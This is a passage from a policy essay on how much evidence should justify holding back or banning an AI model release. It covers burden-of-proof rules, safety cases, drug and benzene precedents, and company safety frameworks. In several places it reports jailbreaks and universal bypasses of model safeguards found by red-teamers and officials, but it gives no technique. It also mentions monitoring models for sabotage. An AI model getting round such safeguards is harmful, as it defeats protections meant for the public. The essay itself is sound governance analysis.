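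The figure is also 20% if investigators could work just as well with the model online, because the developer could still switch it off when they finished. Weak evidence justifies holding back a closed model only if the danger is concentrated in the next few weeks, for instance because attackers know of a bypass and will hurry to use it before the developer fixes it. If half the risk fell in the first month, the required probability would be 2%. A developer can't release open weights and then switch them off after an investigation, so the case for a short delay on weak evidence is much stronger for open-weight models.

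### When waiting is worth its cost

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose officials put the probability of harm from the open-weight model at 3%. The expected harm is $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion benefit, so they would permit the release today. But a one-month study that reliably showed whether the model would cause harm would avoid that $1.2 billion and lose about $0.16 billion in benefits, a net gain of roughly $1 billion. If the study took a year, the lost benefits would slightly exceed the harm avoided. A less accurate test can therefore be worth more if it takes a month instead of a year.

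A weak test may not be worth running even if it takes only a month. If officials thought a model was 50% likely to cause serious harm, a small trial that could lower their estimate only to 45% would not change what they should do.

Delay can also cause harm by keeping a model from people who would use it for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a case where sophisticated attackers have more ways than defenders to get an equivalent model, such as theft or a foreign release. In the baseline, these attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get one, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year without a release, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. These figures rest on assumed rates, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Casual misusers have few other ways to get such a model, so publishing it gives them nearly its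 full benefit, and some of the resulting losses may be permanent.

Releasing the model to defenders first may be better than blocking it or releasing it to everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of release decisions, found that a limited early release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which new model the developer was releasing. It assumes attackers stay one generation behind during the early release.

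As Commey points out, early access protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If repairs took three months on average, and attackers found substitutes at the rate in Commey's baseline, a 30-day head start would be enough only about 27% of the time, and a six-month head start about 74%. A hold long enough for an investigation may therefore be much too short for defenders to finish their repairs.

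### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows most of the numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply them for cyberattacks by estimating the extra harm from a model and adjusting that figure for how the model is released. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, to keep the added harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to it to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

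Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and they warn that the calculation does not determine release decisions. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. Their work is more useful for showing what auditors need to measure, such as how often access checks admit the wrong people.

Rough probabilities can be enough to make a decision. In the example above, experts who disagreed about whether the risk from the closed model was 3% or 15% would all support a hold over doing nothing, and none would support a permanent ban. The rule doesn't settle the decision when the experts' range includes the required probability.

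People also disagree about values. Someone has to decide how many lost jobs or delayed medical discoveries would equal a death, and whether to count a company's profits as a public benefit. Criminal law has a similar problem when courts restrict people who might commit a crime. Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* examines proposals to set the required probability by weighing costs and benefits, and finds that they raise several difficult questions.

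A developer's calculation will differ from society's even if both use the same probability of harm. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm but bear the whole cost of a delay, the probability would have to be ten times as high before a delay was worthwhile for the developer.

The rule works worst when the possible harm is extreme. If an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, it would be worth losing $2 billion to avoid a 1 in 5,000 chance of one. No red-team exercise can distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000, so anybody with a frightening scenario could justify a ban. The developer could reply that the model had a 1 in 5,000 chance of helping to stop a pandemic, which would be equally hard to disprove.

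One alternative is to set a limit on something testers can measure. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that independent bodies help set risk thresholds with a margin of safety, and that developers be ready to refuse a release when a model approaches a threshold. This avoids estimating a tiny probability for each model, but the people choosing the margin still have to weigh extra caution against its drawbacks.

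### Should officials show danger, or developers show safety?

Suppose the required probability for a permanent ban is 20%, as in the example. If officials must show that serious harm is more likely than not, they will have to permit models with a risk between 20% and 50%, whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. If developers must show that a model is at least 99% likely to be safe, models with a risk between 1% and 20% will stay off the market, even though their benefit exceeds their expected harm. Either rule can be too strict or too lenient, but a missing study helps the developer only when officials bear the burden of proof. When the developer bears it, the missing study hurts the developer.

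The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the records and the money for tests. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to drug companies, which must do the research themselves rather than wait for government auditors to find a danger. Developers also have less reason to look for problems if a lack of evidence counts in their favour. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies not to write down product dangers, because an opposing lawyer might later use the documents in court.

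The main objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe, so the requirement, taken literally, would ban all such models. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, a version of the same post on LessWrong, preferred "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that in practice a company would report how much red-teaming it had done and that it had found no problems. For the reasons given in the earlier discussion of failed searches, such a report may be very weak evidence of safety. Another commenter worried that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones go first.

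Putting the burden of proof on officials protects developers and users from arbitrary orders, since officials have to find a reason for each order and defend it. But officials may need the developer's cooperation to get the evidence. If they can't compel that cooperation, a secretive company would be safer from regulation than an open one.

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from treating a failure to rule out a danger as a finding that the danger exists. The Active Site trial neither showed nor ruled out that AI doubled novices' success in the laboratory. On that evidence, whoever bore the burden of proof would have lost, whether an official who had to show a doubling or a developer who had to rule one out.

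Failing to rule out a danger can be a good reason for precautions. The biological safeguards that companies added on this basis in 2025 inconvenienced users slightly, while the possible harm was enormous. The same uncertain result would be a much weaker reason to withdraw a model permanently. It is also weak evidence if the test was too poor to rule out the danger, because every model would then get the same result.

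### Safety cases

The usual proposal is for a developer with the burden of proof to meet it by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Engineers in several other industries already write them. A safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives the evidence for each.

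For Claude Fable 5, the overall claim might have been that public access would not significantly increase successful attacks on important computer networks. Anthropic could have divided it as follows:

| Supporting claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The safeguards stop most attempts to use the model's hacking abilities | Red-teaming by outside experts with enough time |
| Known bypasses do not expose abilities that other public models lack | Attempts to use each bypass on tasks only Mythos 5 can do |
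| Monitoring finds attackers before they do serious damage | Tests in which investigators don't know which accounts belong to testers |
| Anthropic can repair a bypass or withdraw the model quickly | Timed exercises and past repairs |

Writing the argument out this way makes it easy to see a gap in the Fable 5 dispute, where neither side published the kind of test listed in the second row.

A safety case can also look stronger than it is. If its overall claim depends on four independent claims, each 95% certain, the overall claim is only about 81% certain. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose risks they understood. A safety case can't exclude a danger nobody has thought of, so for a new kind of AI model it may create a false sense of safety. The developer also writes the safety case and has an interest in its conclusion. A regulator should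 therefore have someone other than the developer look for missing claims as well as check the evidence for the claims it makes.

### Shifting the burden for a limited time

Between these two rules is a compromise. Developers could release closed models without first proving them safe, but a credible demonstration would shift the burden to them for a limited time. It might work like this:

1. Someone gives the regulator a demonstration that is reproducible, that qualified people have checked, and that appears to give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.
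2. The regulator shares it with the developer and states in writing which danger it may indicate. If the danger is urgent, the regulator also restricts the model.
3. The developer has 30 days to show that the danger is not real, or to fix it. If it does neither, the restriction stays until the deadline.
4. After 30 days the restriction ends, unless the regulator can now show that the danger is probable enough to justify a longer one.

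The developer loses if evidence is missing during the 30 days, and the regulator loses if it is missing afterwards. This fits the decision rule, because a short restriction needs less evidence than a long one. It also gives both sides a reason to investigate quickly.

The question in the second step has to be one that a developer can answer in 30 days. A developer could show whether this method lets users complete hacking tasks that other public models can't, given that the AI Security Institute needed only days for its own Fable 5 jailbreak. It couldn't prove in that time that the model is safe. A 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the actual suspension of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic would have had a written question to answer instead of several officials' conflicting conditions.

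Competitors, regulators and developers could all abuse such a system. A competitor could submit one demonstration after another, and a regulator could turn a series of 30-day restrictions into a ban. Requiring substantially new evidence for each restriction would help with both. A developer could also just wait for the 30 days to end, so regulators would need the power to demand access and run their own tests. Small developers might not have the staff to respond in time, so the regulator might have to pay for their testing.

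Releasing open weights is irreversible, so shifting the burden after release is useless. The developer should have to answer any credible demonstration before publishing the weights. The simple 30-day limit wouldn't work here either, because it would allow automatic release on day 31. It would be better to set the regulator a deadline for a reasoned decision, which the developer could appeal.

### Drugs, benzene and emergency withdrawals

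Other fields have divided the burden in quite different ways:

| Decision | Who has the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a new US drug | The company | That tests show the drug is safe, with "substantial evidence" that it works |
| Workplace limit on benzene, after the 1980 decision | The agency | That a significant risk is more likely than not |
| Emergency suspension of an approved drug | The health secretary, with a hearing afterwards | An "imminent hazard" to public health |

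Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new drug without an approved application. The government must refuse an application if the tests are inadequate, if they don't show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed that last ground in August 2026. The test for whether the drug works is "substantial evidence," which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, though one good clinical trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough.

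Drug law requires the company to produce the evidence, and that rule transfers well to AI. So does the provision that lets a company meet officials before a trial to agree on its design and size. Once testing begins, officials can change a written agreement without the company's consent only if they identify a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. An AI developer and a regulator could agree before testing on which result would block a release, so that neither could change that threshold after seeing the data.

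The safety test for drugs applies poorly to AI models. Officials judge whether a drug is safe under the conditions on its label, but people who misuse a model ignore its intended uses. A drug also stays the same during years of trials, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Finally, a drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, while an attacker uses a model to harm somebody else.

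The opposite happened in the benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost more than $600 million over the first six years. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths in that time among about 30,000 workers.

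The Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which no majority joined in full. He held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that it could not rely on a lack of evidence that the risk was zero. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the law.

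This standard requires the agency to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists, which is less demanding than showing that the harm itself is more likely than not to occur. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant. He also said that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A year later, in its cotton dust decision, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld another OSHA limit although the agency had not weighed the limit's costs against its benefits.

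An AI regulator could use the same two levels. To justify a 30-day hold in the earlier example, officials would have to show it was more likely than not that the probability of serious harm exceeded 1%. They would not have to show that an attack was more likely than not to happen. Showing that testers can jailbreak the model would not be enough, because that is true of nearly every model, much as some cancer risk might exist at any level of benzene.

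OSHA had decades of health records from exposed workers, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Stevens also relied on OSHA's ability to correct mistakes by requiring medical tests of workers at lower exposures and tightening the limit if they became ill. Monitoring a closed model allows similar corrections, but there is no equivalent for open weights. The decision also interpreted only one law. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a toxic substance was safe. Congress could do the same for AI.

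Emergency powers let officials act before either side has proved its case. The health secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately on finding an imminent hazard, but must notify the company promptly and offer a fast hearing. The secretary must make the decision personally and state the findings in the order. Congress gave OSHA much narrower emergency powers. When OSHA tried to impose the lower benzene limit as an emergency measure in 1977, a court blocked the limit two days before it was due to take effect.

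Acting first and holding the hearing soon afterwards suits closed AI models, which a developer can switch back on. For open weights, an emergency power would help only before release. Drug law also has a milder form of emergency suspension for experiments on people, called a clinical hold. Officials must give the specific information behind a hold in writing, and if the company asks them to lift it, they must answer with reasons within 30 days. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was as fast as an emergency suspension but came with little written reasoning. Officials could have acted just as fast and sent their reasons a few days later.

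### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The choice of burden and standard is also central to a wider debate about whether governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Politicians had opposed a California AI safety bill on similar grounds, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

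Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and publish what suits them. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

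Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made a similar argument. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, eventually called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that every such call is a delaying tactic. They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing five authors' industry affiliations. Readers should have known about these affiliations, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

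Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They describe the likely burden of registration as a little unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a large company, but an independent risk assessment could be a serious expense for a small one.

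Bommasani and a partly different group of colleagues took a similar view of evidence in 2025. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty, and argued that policy should help produce evidence faster. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who break a company's terms of service by jailbreaking its models in good faith. They also favoured agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do if it appears.

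The two groups therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Neither offers a standard of proof for blocking a particular model. Under the decision rule, a duty to test a model and report the results should require very little evidence of danger, because it is a small burden compared with a ban. A permanent ban is substantive regulation and should require much more evidence. A 30-day hold is also substantive regulation because it takes a product off the market, but it can produce evidence if the regulator has to state the question and the developer has to answer it.

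## How AI companies turn test results into release decisions

Most release decisions never reach a regulator. A company tests its own model, compares the results with a policy it wrote itself, and decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 developers that had published such a policy, usually called a safety framework. Most frameworks work in four steps:

1. The company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets a capability threshold for each danger.
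2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold or are close to one.
3. If a model has, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before release and protect the weights from theft.
4. Named people decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Nine of the 12 policies include conditions for halting a release if the safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is typical in some ways. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, has no threshold for hacking but has thresholds for four other dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for, and automated research. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months and write a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive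 and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approve the risk report and decide what to release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

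### "Significantly", "meaningful" and "uniquely"

The thresholds for biological weapons sound alike but ask different questions.

| Company | What the model must be able to do | What its help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Unspecified for known weapons; for new ones, the best AI models of 2023 |
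| OpenAI | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | "Uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | By implication, everything else available, including rival models |

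METR recorded the Google DeepMind and Meta wording in December 2025, and later versions may differ.

Suppose a trial finds that 5% of novices complete a dangerous task with ordinary tools and 10% complete it with a new model, but a rival's model already on sale raises the rate just as much. None of the four companies' definitions includes a numerical cutoff that would decide this case. Anthropic could call the help significant because it doubles the success rate, or insignificant because 90% of novices still fail. OpenAI would have to ignore the rival's model, because it did not exist in 2021, and decide whether five percentage points are meaningful. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the extra harm, which depends on how many people would try the task. Meta could conclude that the new model enables nothing uniquely and so falls below its critical threshold, though its two lower thresholds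 depend on the amount of uplift.

The companies also have to decide how sure they must be. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance, with a sixfold safety margin. The company later admitted in its policy updates that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The current version requires less in advance, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

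The standard for safeguards is also open to interpretation. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model can help make known weapons offer a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It expects this to require safeguards that are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. Under that wording, a jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts, or stops working after a day, would not defeat the argument, but a stable universal jailbreak probably would. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet for known weapons but does not guarantee it will. It commits more firmly to keeping its safeguards at least as strong as those it already has.

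OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company isn't committing to much because it never says what level of assurance is enough. The criticism is fair, since a company could satisfy that wording with either a week or a year of red-teaming.

### Claude Opus 4: acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. A model would reach the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

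In a small trial by Anthropic, novices with Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than novices without it. This result made it very hard to argue that the model was far below this threshold, though it did not prove that the model had crossed it. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter package of safeguards that combines classifiers, access controls and monitoring with tighter security for the weights.

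The wording of Anthropic's policy affected the decision more than the size of the trial did. The policy required evidence of a safe distance from danger, so weak data led to stronger safeguards. If it had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have pointed to the handful of participants and the mistakes in their plans, and released the model as usual.

Anthropic also made the ASL-3 standard slightly easier to meet that month. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, removed the requirement to protect the weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That is a reasonable argument about novices, but changing a standard in the month the company first has to apply it invites suspicion even when the reasons are good.

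### Fable and Mythos: one model, two releases

Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 was dangerous but had no such doubt about Mythos. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Finding and exploiting flaws in real software is much better evidence of a dangerous ability than graded plans are.

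Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company relied on its own judgement when deciding how to release Mythos. It first limited the model to selected organisations. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held the model back for four months. In June 2026 Anthropic released the successor in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than any earlier model's.

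Splitting the release lets a company use different evidence for different users. For Fable 5, Anthropic needed to know whether the public could get past the safeguards, which red-teamers can test. For Mythos 5, it needed to know whether each customer was trustworthy and could keep its access secure, which calls for background checks. Defenders got the full model months earlier than if Anthropic had waited for safeguards good enough to release it to everyone.

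This method's weakness is that the public version depends entirely on its safeguards. A developer that isn't sure a model is dangerous can respond to a jailbreak by arguing that the filter was holding back little of concern. Anthropic had already publicly described what Fable 5's filter was holding back, which is why a modest bypass could alarm officials enough to bring about the June withdrawal. A company that releases a model this way should test in advance what each kind of bypass would expose, because it will have little time to do so afterwards.

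### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In the tests reported in GPT-5.6's system card, neither Sol nor Terra completed an attack on a well-defended target on its own. OpenAI rated Sol High and released it.

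The UK's AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks before the launch, but OpenAI mitigated the ones it reported and released the model. That may have been the right decision for a model that couldn't complete such attacks alone. But the last round of testing had also produced a universal jailbreak, so there was little reason to conclude that testers had found them all. The framework contains no success rate or search time for judging whether the remaining risk was small enough.

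OpenAI treated its next major model, Astra, differently. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing as well as in use.

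OpenAI took precautions before establishing that the model had crossed the danger threshold, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. But its public statement gave no test scores and did not specify what result would later rule the danger out, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI was being careful enough.

### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several delays at once, and some news reports mixed them up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a release. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes from the essay ties the six weeks to something else:

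| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |

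The first row is the release decision. Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not cite an attack or a dangerous output. The reasoning is that a classifier that lets through one harmful request in 1,000 may be adequate for a model that gives mediocre help, but not for one that gives excellent help. If a company waited for a frightening demonstration before improving the classifier, the failure it was trying to prevent would already have happened.

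Anthropic seems to have gone beyond its written policy here. For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy's minimum is classifiers as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", and that minimum stays the same as the models improve. The November standard rose with the models, which makes more sense, but in his explanation Amodei didn't say what the standard was or how far short of it the classifiers fell.

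Better testing may have played a part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who had attacked its biological classifiers for rewards between April and September 2026. The company aimed for the system to match or beat their combined findings, and said in October that it had done so. A stronger red team will make the same classifiers look worse, and if a company punished its testers for this, its tests would soon become weaker.

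Anthropic announced the delays 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is some evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay by a leading company, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate a long delay, or any delay by a company that is falling behind.

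### Where company rules work well

Companies can act quickly. OpenAI restricted Astra after only a few days of tests, far less time than a large uplift trial takes. Companies also have the best evidence, because they can test a model without its safeguards, watch it during training and read what users ask it to do. Officials dealing with Fable 5 had to rely on a report from another company, and nobody outside OpenAI could have warned about Astra as early.

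A company can take precautions on evidence that would not satisfy a court. Anthropic did not have to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous before adding classifiers, and nobody could appeal the decision. The company could also choose among many responses, including a stricter filter, a smaller group of users or a later launch.

Some frameworks include checks on the people in charge. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report breaches anonymously, and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its process, not whether its decisions were right. An outside review of the risk report itself is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

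### Vague thresholds, changing promises and commercial pressure

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta between B− and C−. They mainly complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Anthropic conceded part of this in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research but acknowledged in its policy updates that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like".

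Anthropic defends flexible wording by arguing that fixed tests go out of date and may miss a new danger or raise the alarm too early. Models have outgrown most biology benchmarks, which supports this argument. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, established risk management requires an organisation to set its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. A company could do this without committing to the same tests for years. Before testing each model, it could write down which results would delay the release, then publish that note with the system card. Anyone could then check whether the company had changed its criteria after seeing the results.

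Companies also change their release rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced this promise with narrower commitments, some of which depend on what competitors do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges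 to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops development alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace. OpenAI describes its own rewrite as a clarification that ties each threshold to specific commitments. Not every change has loosened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report.

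The company's argument about pausing alone is strongest when applied to stopping research altogether. It is weaker when applied to releasing a particular model with inadequate safeguards, since withholding that model does not stop a company from doing safety research or selling its existing products. Anthropic delayed releases in November, for example, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delays as voluntary. But customers, rivals and the public can't plan around a precaution that the company is free to drop next time.

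Commercial pressure affects all of these judgements, because the executives who approve a release are also responsible for revenue. Amodei replies with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff, and competitors copy the practices once candidates tell them why they chose Anthropic. This probably does happen with inexpensive practices. A long delay is expensive, though, and the four companies' retreat from their pause pledges suggests that competition can also lower standards. Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, and he calls for legislation in the same essay.

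### What changes for open weights

These frameworks rely on companies being able to add safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability. This mostly doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can run the weights without the safeguards. The frameworks typically also require better protection against theft, which is pointless once the developer has published the weights.

An uncertain test result therefore requires a different decision from an open-weight developer. When Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far below the threshold, it added safeguards and released the model on schedule. An open-weight developer with the same evidence would have to withhold the weights, offer the model only through its own servers, or remove the dangerous ability so that further training couldn't easily restore it. Waiting for better classifiers, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would help only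 if the developer kept the model on its own servers.

Open-weight models need a different test from closed ones. A developer can release a closed model above a capability threshold if its safeguards hold. An open-weight model has to stay below the threshold even after a skilled team trains it further, with a margin for techniques not yet invented. Because the developer can't recall released weights, the people who approve the release need stronger evidence of safety than they would for the same model behind an API.

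When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, it found no published framework of this kind at Z.AI, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which all develop open-weight models. It also urged Mistral to publish one. Z.AI has since co-written the framework by Tse and colleagues.

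## What governments may demand and block

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks and often do. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made parts of these frameworks compulsory, but most of the new rules let officials demand information about a model without letting them stop its release. There are two main exceptions. The European Commission gained the power to restrict models in August 2026, and the US Commerce Department has used export-control law to restrict them.

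| Rules in December 2026 | Evidence | Who judges it | Standard | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, including red-teaming, and a risk report | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer's own written criteria; the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to order safeguards | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
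| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | Whether it followed its framework and told the truth | Fines, but no block |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer | Much the same as in California | Fines, but no block on safety grounds |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for classified hacking tests | The director of the NSA | Classified | Nothing |
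| US export-control letter | Whatever officials already have | The Commerce Department | An "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use or user | A licence requirement, which can amount to a ban |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify which test result should stop a release. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives more detail, and developers can sign the code to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

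A signatory has to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If not, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead. Because signatories choose their own tiers, two of them could make opposite decisions on the same test result. But each has to justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, so it would be harder to change them quietly after a bad result.

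The code also requires testers to work as hard at drawing out a model's abilities as misusers realistically would. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, but a company that looked for qualified ones early and found none can proceed without them.

A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must not create materially different routes to harm, score more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, or have known differences likely to increase the risk. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. This requirement helps prevent small increases in risk from accumulating, as they could if a developer compared each model only with the one just before it. The exemption suits a cheaper version of an existing model but would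 not have covered a jump in ability like Mythos's.

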